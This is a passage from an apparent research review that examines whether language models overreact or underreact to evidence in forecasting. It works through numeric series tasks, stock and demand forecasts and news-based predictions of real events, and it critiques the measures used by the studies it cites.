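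Measurement error could account for part of this underreaction. The probability of a whole sentence is a noisy measure of how well it fits an author, and random error in the likelihood ratios flattens the slope. Based on the published figures, the true slopes for the largest model in each of the five families would still be below 1, between 0.74 and 0.93, even if all the scatter came from such errors. Imran and colleagues also found that the slope was flatter for less probable evidence, which suggests that the unusual wording of some sentences contributed.

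Differences between the studies may explain why these slopes seem to contradict the Adam experiment, in which models moved much further than their own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues read token probabilities from small models trained only to predict text, while Li and Rui asked chatbots for numbers. The prior for Adam's field was also only about 2%, and neglecting a prior that low can more than offset underweighting the evidence, as in the disease example.

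## Forecasting the next number in a series

When a computer generates a series of numbers by a fixed rule, the experimenter knows exactly how far the latest number should move a forecast. This avoids the main problem with descriptions of people, which is that nobody has measured how common the traits are. Most of these experiments use a series with a long-run average of 0 and the rule

next number = ρ × latest number + random shock

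The persistence, ρ (rho), is the share of today's value that carries over to tomorrow. The best forecast is ρ times the latest number. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, which starts each day from where it ended the day before.

### The error-revision test

Duffy and colleagues used the usual test for overreaction, which regresses forecast errors on forecast revisions. A revision is how much a forecaster changes her forecast of a number after seeing the latest value. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, credit the approach to Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015).

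Suppose that ρ is 0.6 and the series stood at 0 yesterday, so a forecaster expected 0 for tomorrow. Today the series jumps to 20, and the right forecast for tomorrow becomes 12. If she believes ρ is 0.8, she revises her forecast up by 16, to 16, and her error (the outcome minus her forecast) will average −4. After a fall to −20, she would revise down by 16 and her error would average +4. Her errors tend to have the opposite sign to her revisions, so the slope is negative. If she believed ρ was 0.4, she would forecast only 8 after the jump, her error would average +4, and the slope would be positive.

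The sign of the slope shows the direction of the mistake, but the slope is a poor measure of the mistake's size. When ρ is 0, the right forecast is always 0, so a forecaster who halved all her forecasts would halve her mistakes and still have the same slope. Purely random forecasts would also have a slope of about −0.5.

A second measure, perceived persistence, avoids both problems. It is the value of ρ that the forecaster seems to use, and it is estimated by regressing the forecasts on the latest number. Random error makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

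### Seeing a signal where there is none

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues tested people with series of this kind in *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023). Gao, Jiang and Yan describe the baseline version in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026). About 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, each saw a graph of 40 past numbers from one of six series, which had a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two numbers and then saw the first of them. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people overreacted to the latest number, and did so more when the series was less persistent and when they had to forecast further ahead.

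The overreaction at zero persistence is hard to reconcile with diagnostic expectations, which predict no revision there, however large θ is. In that theory, forecasters exaggerate a real signal, but someone who revises at zero persistence has seen a signal where there is none. In an earlier draft, Afrouzi and colleagues (2021) noted that the usual models of expectations do not easily explain how overreaction varies between settings.

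The two-weight formula has the same difficulty. Take the long-run spread of the numbers as the prior and the latest number as the evidence, and let *r* be the evidence weight divided by the prior weight (*b*/*a*). If the shocks follow a bell curve, the judge will forecast as if the persistence were

*r*ρ / (1 − ρ² + *r*ρ²)

A judge with *r* = 2 would treat a persistence of 0.6 as 0.88 and a persistence of 0.2 as 0.38, but would correctly treat 0 as 0. People, however, exaggerate persistence most when it is lowest, so their mistake must come before any weighing, when they judge how informative the latest number is.

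The formula also shows that single-number forecasts can't separate base-rate neglect from likelihood exaggeration. A judge who neglects the prior (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 1) forecasts the same number as one who exaggerates the evidence (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), but with more uncertainty. If ρ is 0.6 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 20, the right forecast also has a standard deviation of 20. The first judge would put it at 24, and the second at 17.

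### Larger and smaller models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter version of the task to six models from 2023 and 2024 that could read charts. They simulated 100 new series at each of the six persistence levels, so the outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. Each model made five rounds of forecasts per series.

The three larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had a perceived persistence close to the true persistence at every level. Like human forecasters, the three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) had a perceived persistence that was too high, especially for the least persistent series. This supports the improvement view, although Bini and colleagues had no parameter count for GPT-4o, so calling it a smaller model is partly a guess.

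Even the larger models appeared biased when forecasting five steps ahead, as people do, but the measure magnifies small errors. The right five-step forecast is ρ⁵ times the latest number, so Bini and colleagues took a fifth root to estimate the perceived persistence. Suppose ρ is 0 and a model's five-step forecast moves by just 3% of the latest number. The fifth root of 0.03 is about 0.5, so a nearly perfect forecaster would seem to have badly overestimated the persistence.

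In another version, Bini and colleagues told the models the form of the rule and that ρ was between 0 and 1, but not its value. The larger models then became more biased, while the same information had made no difference to people. Some of this change may be reasonable. An estimate of ρ from forty numbers has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is 0. A Bayesian who knows that ρ can't be negative, and has no other reason to favour one value over another, would rule out negative values, so her estimate would average about 0.14 when the true value is 0.

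### A newer model with steeper slopes

Gao and colleagues gave the task to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, before training it to forecast better. They supplied the past values as numbers instead of a chart. The table compares the model's error-revision slopes with those of two imaginary forecasters, one with diagnostic expectations (θ = 0.39) and one that repeats the latest number plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 15. Each value is chosen so that the forecaster's slope for the random walk matches the model's.

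| Persistence | Qwen3-32B | Diagnostic expectations | Latest number plus random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | No revisions | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Gao and colleagues point out that overreaction is strongest for the least persistent series, as it is in people. Diagnostic expectations can't explain this, since they predict almost the same slope at every persistence above 0. A forecaster who repeats the latest number with some random error fits the results much better. The fit isn't exact, because at zero persistence that forecaster's answers would have a standard deviation of 25, while the model's had a standard deviation of 19.

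At zero persistence, the model's slope of −0.456 doesn't show that it was following the latest number, because two sets of random forecasts with the same spread as the model's would have a slope of −0.44. The model was certainly forecasting badly, since its answers varied almost as much as the series itself when they should have stayed near 0. At a persistence of 1, repeating the latest number is correct, so treating a temporary change as permanent can't explain the slope of −0.260. Random error or projecting a recent trend could explain it.

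The difference between the tests may explain why a 2025 model did worse than GPT-4. Random error makes the error-revision slope negative but doesn't bias perceived persistence, so a model that is right on average but erratic would fail the test that Gao and colleagues used and pass the one that Bini and colleagues used. The wording of the question may matter too. Gao and colleagues asked for the expected change from the latest number because they thought that people looking at a graph start from the last point. A model that cautiously answers "no change" is repeating the latest number, which is an especially poor forecast when persistence is 0.

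### Stable and unstable demand

Kremer and colleagues (2011) had people forecast the next day's demand for a product. In the stable setting, demand varied randomly around a fixed level, so the forecaster should have ignored the latest figure. In the unstable setting, most changes were permanent, so she should have followed it closely. The researchers measured people's responses with a smoothing factor, which is the share of the latest forecast error that a forecaster adds to her next forecast. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated the experiment with 11 models in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* and reported the factors for four of them.

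| Forecaster | Stable setting | Unstable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.94 |
| Humans | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

If the forecast is 500 and demand turns out to be 600, the right next forecast is 500 in the stable setting and 594 in the unstable one. People moved to about 559 and 589 on average, and GPT-4 moved to about 516 and 533.

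All 11 models overreacted in the stable setting and underreacted in the unstable one, as people did. This resembles the finding by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler that people overweight weak signals and underweight strong ones. But the test is easy to pass, because a model that always used a factor of 0.3 would count as human-like in both settings.

All four models reacted less than people in both settings, which made them more accurate than people in the stable setting and much less accurate in the unstable one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are on average more rational than people in experiments with a single decision-maker, but in this experiment that holds only in the stable setting. The original study was published long before these models, so it could have been in their training data, but that would not have given them the answers because they had to forecast from the demand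 figures in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not use any model's reasoning mode.

### Stock returns

Actual stock returns have very little persistence, and over a few weeks they tend to reverse slightly. A forecast should therefore hardly change after a good week, and if anything should fall. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the next week. They gave it only the last 12 weeks of returns, without names or dates.

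Both people and GPT-4o ranked recent winners too high. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, while people gave it about three times as much. The model also reacted more to recent gains than to recent losses, whereas people reacted more to losses.

These results show the direction of the error better than its size. Past returns explained only 4% of the variation in people's rankings, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, because people could use other information about the companies. Rankings also don't show how large a difference in returns the forecaster expects. A model would rank last week's winner first even if it expected that stock to do better by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

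Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Qwen3-32B to forecast the next month's return for large American companies in the S&P 500. When a stock's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast was 3.9 points higher. The actual return in the next month was about half a point lower, although that reversal was only marginally significant. Random error can't explain the 3.9 points, because it wouldn't make forecasts follow the latest return. This result is better evidence than the slope at zero persistence that the model treats a number as predictive when it has almost no predictive value.

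Chen and colleagues also simulated market returns with different degrees of persistence. They gave GPT-4o 12 monthly returns at a time and asked whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. The weight on the latest return was 6.6 when persistence was 0.9, 6.4 when it was 0, and 5.9 when it was −0.9, where good and bad months tend to alternate. The weight should vary much more with persistence. A return one point above average should raise the expected six-month total by about 4.2 points when persistence is 0.9, leave it unchanged at 0, and lower it by about 0.2 points at −0.9.

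GPT-4o seems to have applied nearly the same rule to every series. A fixed rule overreacts more when persistence is lower because the right response is smaller, so it would reproduce the human pattern without being especially sensitive to weak signals. Twelve months of data is too little to estimate persistence well, but enough to notice when returns change direction almost every month.

Memorization of what happened to these stocks probably doesn't explain the errors. A model that had memorized the actual returns would have predicted some reversals and made better forecasts. Chen and colleagues also ran contests on data from after GPT-4o's training cutoff, and the weight on the latest return was 25.6, compared with 23.3 before the cutoff. Gao and colleagues tested returns from 2016 to 2024, which could overlap with Qwen3-32B's training data, but they too removed names and dates.

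Chen and colleagues also asked for ranges, which could help separate neglect of the prior from exaggeration of the evidence. GPT-4o's 80% ranges for monthly stock returns contained the outcome 69% of the time, whereas ranges taken directly from past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. The model's lower rate looks like exaggeration, but it mostly missed unusually large gains, so it may just have failed to allow for the lopsided distribution of stock returns.

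### Verbal questions and corrective prompts

Bini and colleagues also gave 12 models ten verbal questions about beliefs, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered all ten correctly, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eight, Llama 3 70B five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Across model families, newer models answered correctly about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors.

The base-rate question was the engineer-lawyer problem, with the description of Jack. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered it correctly every time. Claude 3 Opus never answered correctly, but only 10% of its answers matched the human error. All four models always answered the Linda problem correctly.

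These successes are weak evidence that the models use base rates in general. Both problems are famous, so the answers were probably in the training data. Bini and colleagues put both versions of Jack's problem in the same prompt, one with 70 engineers and one with 30. The description was identical, so the prompt showed that only the base rate had changed, which Kahneman and Tversky's participants could not see. Li and Rui used a less famous variant and found that GPT-4 almost ignored the base rate when the description was stereotyped.

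When Bini and colleagues told the 12 models to think of themselves as rational investors, the share of correct answers to the belief questions rose by only about 3 percentage points. Longer prompts, such as a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's research on risky choices, worked no better and sometimes made answers worse, but the researchers tested those only on choices between gambles. The table shows the results for the forecasting tasks. Its last column is for prompts that described extrapolation, the habit of expecting recent trends to continue, and told the model to avoid it.

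| Measure | No correction | "Rational investor" | Warning about extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, slope at zero persistence | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 |
| Qwen3-32B, slope for a random walk | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 |
| Qwen3-32B, weight on a stock's latest monthly return | 0.394 | 0.430 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4o, weight on the market's latest monthly return | 9.17 | Not tested | 6.21 |

Naming the specific mistake helped more than a general call to be rational. GPT-4o's weight also fell to 7.61 when Chen and colleagues told it to analyse the data and apply a suitable model. The slope can't show whether the warning worked at zero persistence, where it seems to have failed, because the slope would have stayed the same if the model had moved all its forecasts halfway towards 0.

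A warning could also improve the results by making the model react less to everything, but then it should cause underreaction when the latest number is informative. This didn't happen for the random walk, where the slope moved towards zero but stayed negative. Still, a warning is useful only to someone who already knows which mistake the model is likely to make, and much of the bias remained even with the warning.

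### Forecasts from old newspapers

J. Leland Bybee gave a language model *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2021, rather than a series of numbers, and asked for its expectations about the economy and financial markets. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?*, the answers closely matched surveys from the same period, including their errors. The economic forecasts underreacted, like the consensus of professional forecasters. The stock return forecasts followed recent returns and tended to be wrong about future ones.

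The same model therefore appeared to underreact in one kind of forecast and overreact in another. But the underreaction may come from averaging, as it did in the median forecasts of Duffy and colleagues' students. If each newspaper article gives the model a different piece of the available information, the average of its answers could underreact even if no single answer did. The extrapolation in its return forecasts is harder to explain by averaging, and it matches what Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found using numbers alone.

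Leakage is a greater concern here than in the other experiments, because articles contain names and events that the model could have seen in training. Memorized outcomes should have made its forecasts too accurate, rather than wrong in the same way as people's. But the model might also have memorized how optimistic people were at the time, which would make its answers resemble the surveys. Bybee checked articles from outside the training period and found the forecasts still correlated with the surveys. That makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the overall match, although the abstract doesn't report separate tests of underreaction and extrapolation on those articles.

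## Revising forecasts of real events after news

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a news article, so researchers compare a model's revision with a substitute for the right answer, usually a human crowd's revision or the eventual outcome. Small models seem to revise their forecasts less than the crowd does after news, but judging by outcomes, they also seem to overestimate the probability of an event once they have read about it.

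### EvolveCast

Yuan and colleagues built the main test of underreaction, EvolveCast, from yes-or-no Metaculus questions that each had at least 100 human forecasts. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the preceding week, and kept the one most similar to the comment. This gave them 1,613 question-article pairs. Each model forecast the event twice, first as of the day the question opened, and then as of the article's date with the headline in the prompt. Three of the six models were small DeepSeek-R1 models trained to reason, and the other three were ordinary models from the same Qwen and Llama families.

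| Model | Revisions in the same direction as the crowd's | Mean squared gap between the two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23.7% | 0.0262 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | 25.3% | 0.0258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0% | 0.0256 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 35.3% | 0.0232 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 0.0267 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 33.6% | 0.0237 |

Only the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd at least a third of the time, the rate expected from picking "up", "down" or "unchanged" at random. The coarse 1–10 scale partly explains the low agreement. Yuan and colleagues counted any movement by the crowd, however small, so a model got no credit for sensibly repeating its answer when the crowd moved by two percentage points. When they asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement rose to 47% for the 7B reasoning model and 49% for the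 8B one.

None of this shows that the revisions were too small. Yuan and colleagues say that models move too little, but, as Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?*, they don't directly compare the size of the models' movements with the crowd's. The squared gaps correspond to a typical difference of 15 or 16 percentage points, which could come from moving too little, too far or in the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues also don't report the score of a model that never revised, which would be the obvious benchmark.

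They repeated the test with token probabilities and got similar results. But they averaged the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, which measures its confidence in that answer, not the probability it assigns to the event. As they describe it, this measure would hardly change if the model switched from a confident "no" to an equally confident "yes".

### The crowd as a reference

Yuan and colleagues didn't use the crowd's probability as it stood. They converted a probability *P* into a confidence score:

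*h* = 1 / (1 + exp[−log₂(2*P*)])

| Crowd's probability | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after conversion | 3% | 9% | 27% | 50% | 64% | 70% | 73% |

The conversion makes little difference to crowd forecasts between about 5% and a third, where it enlarges changes by at most a fifth or so. Above a third, it shrinks them, so a crowd that goes from 50% to 90% appears to move by 20 points instead of 40. The converted forecasts have a ceiling that the models' answers don't, so a model that copied the crowd perfectly would get a poor score. If both went from 60% to 90%, the crowd's converted revision would be 13 points and the model's 30. The squared gap would be 0.027, as bad as the worst average in the table. A model that never changed its forecast would do better, with a squared gap of 0.018.

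The conversion therefore can't have created the finding of underreaction, since it makes the crowd look less responsive for most probabilities. But it makes the squared gap a bad measure of whether a model moved by the right amount. The signs may also be mismatched. Yuan and colleagues define *P* as the probability the crowd gave the correct outcome, whereas the model's number is the probability of "yes". Unless they converted one to match the other, a model that followed the crowd would seem to move in the opposite direction on every question that resolved "no".

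A bigger problem is the crowd's extra information. Its revision runs from the day the question opened to the day of the article, so it can reflect months of news. The revision also includes the passage of time, which usually lowers the chance that something will happen by a deadline. But the crowd may not have reacted to the article by the day it appeared. Crowds can also react too slowly. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) reports that live prices on basketball games underreact at first to what happens on court.

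Two further results suggest that these models have problems beyond weighing news. First, even when Yuan and colleagues put the crowd's current forecast in the prompt, agreement with the crowd was only 28% to 31% for the three reasoning models. If both prompts included that forecast, a model could have got the direction of every large shift right by copying it. Second, agreement fell slightly for the two larger reasoning models when they saw all the news since the question opened. When asked directly for a direction, the 7B model wrongly answered "up" 278 times with all the news on questions where the crowd hadn't moved, compared with 221 times after a single headline.

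EvolveCast is good evidence that small models respond erratically to headlines, but it only weakly supports the claim that their evidence weight is below 1. We can infer little from it about current models, which are far more capable.

### How far larger models move

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven larger models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 questions from Manifold, a prediction market. Each model forecast first with no information, then with neutral background, a short summary of facts, and finally more facts and some analysis. A language model that didn't know the outcomes wrote this material. The average probability the seven models gave to the actual outcome rose from 52% to 57%.

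In another version, the writer knew the outcome but was told not to state it, and the average rose to 69%. An audit found explicit leaks in fewer than 2% of these texts. Either the writer who knew the outcome chose and strengthened facts that pointed to it, or the writer without hindsight produced weaker evidence. Jenkins and Cardei can't fully separate these explanations. The effect on measured responsiveness is still large enough to concern experimenters who prepare evidence after the outcome is known.

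A five-point rise in the average probability given to the truth does not establish underreaction, because a perfect Bayesian could produce it. Suppose she starts at 50% on every question and finds evidence that justifies moving to either 68% or 32%. She is right 68% of the time, so the average probability she gives to the truth is 0.68 × 68% + 0.32 × 32%, or about 56%. The average rises by only 6 points, although she moved every forecast by 18. If she had exaggerated the same evidence and answered 90% or 10%, the average would have risen to 64%, but her Brier score would have worsened from 0.22 to 0.27. Overreaction therefore raises this measure as long as the evidence points the right way more often than not.

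Jenkins and Cardei's regression measure also penalizes models that start close to the truth, because they have less room to improve. They prove that with four levels of evidence, a forecast that only moves towards the truth can gain at most 0.4 times its initial distance from the truth per level on this measure. With the blind evidence, the models gained about 8.5% of that maximum. GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 gained about 2.5 points per level, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.3.

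Current models can change their probabilities substantially in response to new information. Jhang gave models in 15 setups, one of them OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, a single sentence that made an everyday conclusion more or less likely. Their probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models use new information only as text to look things up in. However, the sentences were not news items, and Jhang makes no claim about whether the changes were the right size. Human annotators had recorded only whether each sentence made the conclusion more or less likely.

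*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then read that President Trump had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and rose to 65%. This multiplied the odds by 35, a large update for news about a different website. The forecast stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% when the agent submitted its answer, because it concluded that the site's maps were static images that rarely change. The correct answer was no. Murphy chose this example, so it can't show what is typical. Forecasts from the five runs on this question also had a standard deviation of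 20 points, so a single before-and-after comparison is a poor measure of any stable weight the agent gives to evidence.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) offers some evidence that excessive caution is the more common fault. Given news sources and the market price, most models assigned lower probabilities than the market to events that then happened. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market price was near that level. However, a model that pulled every answer towards 50% would show the same pattern whether or not it had read any news. The comparison also covers only events that happened, so it doesn't show how the models forecast the ones that didn't.

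### More coverage, higher forecasts

Comparing models' forecasts with outcomes shows a different fault. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small models on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Only 15% of the questions had the answer "yes". The models searched a set of 17.4 million news articles, using only those collected in the 60 days before each forecast. They rated the results for relevance and summarized the best ones. The final forecast was the median of five.

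| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news, base-rate prompt | 39% | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 3 8B, news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |

The last column gives the probability that an event that happened was forecast as more likely than one that didn't. It rose with news, so the models did learn something about which events were more likely. But their forecasts also rose overall, which worsened their Brier scores more than the better ranking improved them. A Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. News increased the first Qwen setup's average error from 18 to 34 points, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in its Brier score. Someone who answered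 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than all five setups.

Under the martingale condition, news should raise the average forecast only to correct forecasts that were too low, but these were already more than twice as high as they should have been. Qwen's base-rate prompt included instructions to consider how often such events happen and to discount speculation. The article filter was changed at the same time to allow at most five articles instead of ten, so either change could explain the improvement.

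Lu and Zhang also used a language model to write five balanced articles per question and added them to the collection. The average forecast then rose by 3.6 points for Qwen, 7.0 for Qwen with the base-rate prompt and 2.9 for Hermes, and all three Brier scores got worse. If balanced coverage has a likelihood ratio near 1, the forecasts should have stayed roughly the same.

This resembles the effect of Dick's uninformative description, which pulled people's answers towards 50%. Most forecasts in a set where 15% of events happen should be below 50%, so a pull towards the middle would raise the average even if the models had no preference for "yes". The balanced articles help to separate such a pull from a preference for "yes". With the base-rate prompt, they pushed 23% of Qwen's low forecasts above 50% and 24% of its high ones below it. The figures for Hermes were 32% and 29%. A pull towards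 the middle, or noise, would produce similar percentages in both directions like these. For Qwen with the ordinary prompt, the figures were 30% and 17%, and its average rose from 49% to about 53%. A pull towards 50% can't easily explain that, so at least one setup seems to have had a preference for "yes".

Such a lean would make sense if models judge by resemblance. Most forecasting questions ask whether something new will happen, and the relevant articles discuss it happening. Reporters write about a possible merger whether or not it goes through, so the existence of coverage is only weak evidence that it will. But the coverage resembles a story in which the merger happens much more than one in which nothing does. Lu and Zhang mention clean runs in which genuine coverage, such as reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump, misled the model, and they suggest that the model treats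 any article on the topic as strong evidence.

These are small models with a simple search system, and better systems benefit from news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that earlier work found search useless or harmful for model forecasts, and reports that more advanced search is critical on many markets. But more research doesn't always help. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows two agents whose forecasts generally improved as they searched. The exception was one agent on ForecastBench, whose confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183, when a justified rise in confidence should have lowered the score.

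### Rumours and recent headlines

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four larger models on 150 questions about events in early 2025, with and without ten news snippets per question. News raised GPT-5's accuracy from 63% to 66% and lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by two to four points. Each of these changes amounts to six questions or fewer. Changes within individual topics were larger. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, but each topic had only 25 questions.

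Their Brier scores are harder to use. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics without news, with 88% of its answers correct. A forecaster who is on the right side of 50% that often can't score worse than 0.34, so the model probably sometimes gave its confidence in the answer "no" where the formula uses the probability of "yes".

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and describe three ways in which news turned right answers into wrong ones:

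- **Recency.** A model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, because the index was near a level it had struggled to pass. After reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it said 54%.
- **Rumour.** A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. Headlines then described such a rise as likely, and it became 65% confident that they would.
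- **Mistaken identity.** Asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, a model read articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered about that.

The tariff case is the clearest example of overweighting. If both confidence figures mean what they seem to, the model's probability went from 15% to 65%, so it treated the headlines as if their likelihood ratio were about 10. The stock market revision only doubled the odds, and one bad outcome can't show that 54% was unreasonable. The error in the trucking show case was a misreading and had nothing to do with how heavily the model weighted evidence. Karkar and Chopra picked these cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases show that leading models of 2025 could overreact to news, but not how often they did.

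*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares people's forecasts with those of models that read the news. Lu cites research showing that expert forecasters revise more often than other people and in smaller steps, and says that in preliminary tests models moved more when they read opposing news. Lu gives no figures for those tests, and small steps don't necessarily mean that forecasters underweight evidence, because someone who revises every day has less new information each time. The calibration results are more informative. Most of the models were overconfident about events they thought likely, but reasonably accurate about events they put below 10%. If they generally exaggerated evidence, their forecasts should have been distorted for both likely and unlikely events, so this too looks more like a lean towards "yes".

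Lu also concludes that experts were far more accurate than the best model, o3, but this compares the experts' median Brier score across questions (0.0225) with o3's average (0.1352). The experts' average was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, though on a smaller set of questions.

### Too little and too much at once

A model can underreact to an article's content and still overreact to the article's existence. Suppose a model gives the evidence a weight of 0.5, and any coverage at all doubles its odds of "yes". The table compares this model with one whose odds don't change because of coverage alone, but which gives both the prior and the evidence a weight of 0.5.

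| Starting forecast | News | Bayes' rule | Lean towards "yes", *b* = 0.5 | No lean, *a* = *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Favourable (likelihood ratio 4) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | Irrelevant (1) | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | Unfavourable (1/4) | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | Irrelevant (1) | 80% | 89% | 67% |

Both models revise a 20% forecast by the correct amount after favourable news, leave it unchanged after unfavourable news, and change it after irrelevant news. A researcher would therefore report underreaction if they used only unfavourable items, but overreaction if they used only irrelevant ones. The odds after favourable news should be 16 times the odds after unfavourable news, but for both models they are only 4 times as high. If each irrelevant article doubled the leaning model's odds, three would raise its forecast from 20% to 67%.

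This explanation could reconcile EvolveCast with Lu and Zhang's results. It also fits the finding that EvolveCast's models gave more wrong "up" answers when they read more headlines. But no study has measured both parts in the same model, so it remains a conjecture.

The first three rows can't distinguish between the two models. One gives too little weight to its prior, which is the human error, while the other leans towards "yes", which is a different problem. The last row distinguishes them because the first model's forecast falls and the second's rises. Researchers would need questions on which the model starts well above 50%, or could reword existing ones so that "yes" means the event doesn't happen. They would also need favourable, unfavourable and irrelevant news for the same question. Jhang's design includes favourable and unfavourable news, but it averages the movements in both directions,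 which cancels out a constant lean.

### Accuracy without the right weights

Models have become about as accurate as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

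Such results make gross errors in weighing evidence unlikely for the best systems, but they are consistent with a wide range of smaller ones. Suppose each question has a 50% prior. A forecaster whose sources are right 80% of the time, and who weighs them correctly, has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster whose sources are right 82% of the time would get the same score if she overweighted them and answered 93% or 7% (an evidence weight of 1.7), or if she underweighted them and answered 71% or 29% (a weight of 0.6). Bots can search more widely than people, and their builders often average several runs, so better information and less noise could make up for weighing the evidence badly.

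Many forecasting systems are also given the crowd's forecast. For questions taken from prediction markets, Murphy's agent and the three systems he compared it with all had the market price in their prompts. If the price already reflects a public news story, a model that reads the story should hardly change its forecast. A system could do well on these questions by staying close to the price, however it would have weighed the news without it.

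## Evidence that arrives in steps

News about a real event usually arrives a piece at a time, so a forecaster may revise several times before anyone knows the outcome. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent gain from showing small models every headline instead of only the latest one. Researchers can still use a series of forecasts to detect overreaction, even when they don't know how strong each piece of news was.

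### Movement and uncertainty

Under the martingale condition, a Bayesian expects her next revision to be zero on average. Her squared changes in belief must therefore equal, on average, the fall in her uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability she assigns. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use this equality to test a whole series of forecasts. They add up the squared changes and call the total movement.

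Suppose a forecaster moves her estimate from 50% to 90% and back to 50%. Her movement is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and then returns to 0.25, so the net reduction is zero and her excess movement is 0.32.

This path alone does not prove overweighting, because a perfect Bayesian will sometimes follow it too. Suppose she receives two independent reports, each right 90% of the time. The table shows her belief in whatever the first report favours.

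| Reports | How often | Belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 82% | 50%, 90%, 98.8% | 0.168 | 0.238 |
| Disagree | 18% | 50%, 90%, 50% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.195 | 0.195 |

A judge with *b* = 2 would make the same moves after reports that were right only 75% of the time. But such reports disagree more often, in 37.5% of cases, so her average movement would be 0.225, while her uncertainty would fall by only 0.149 on average. Detecting that she overweights the reports therefore requires averaging over many paths.

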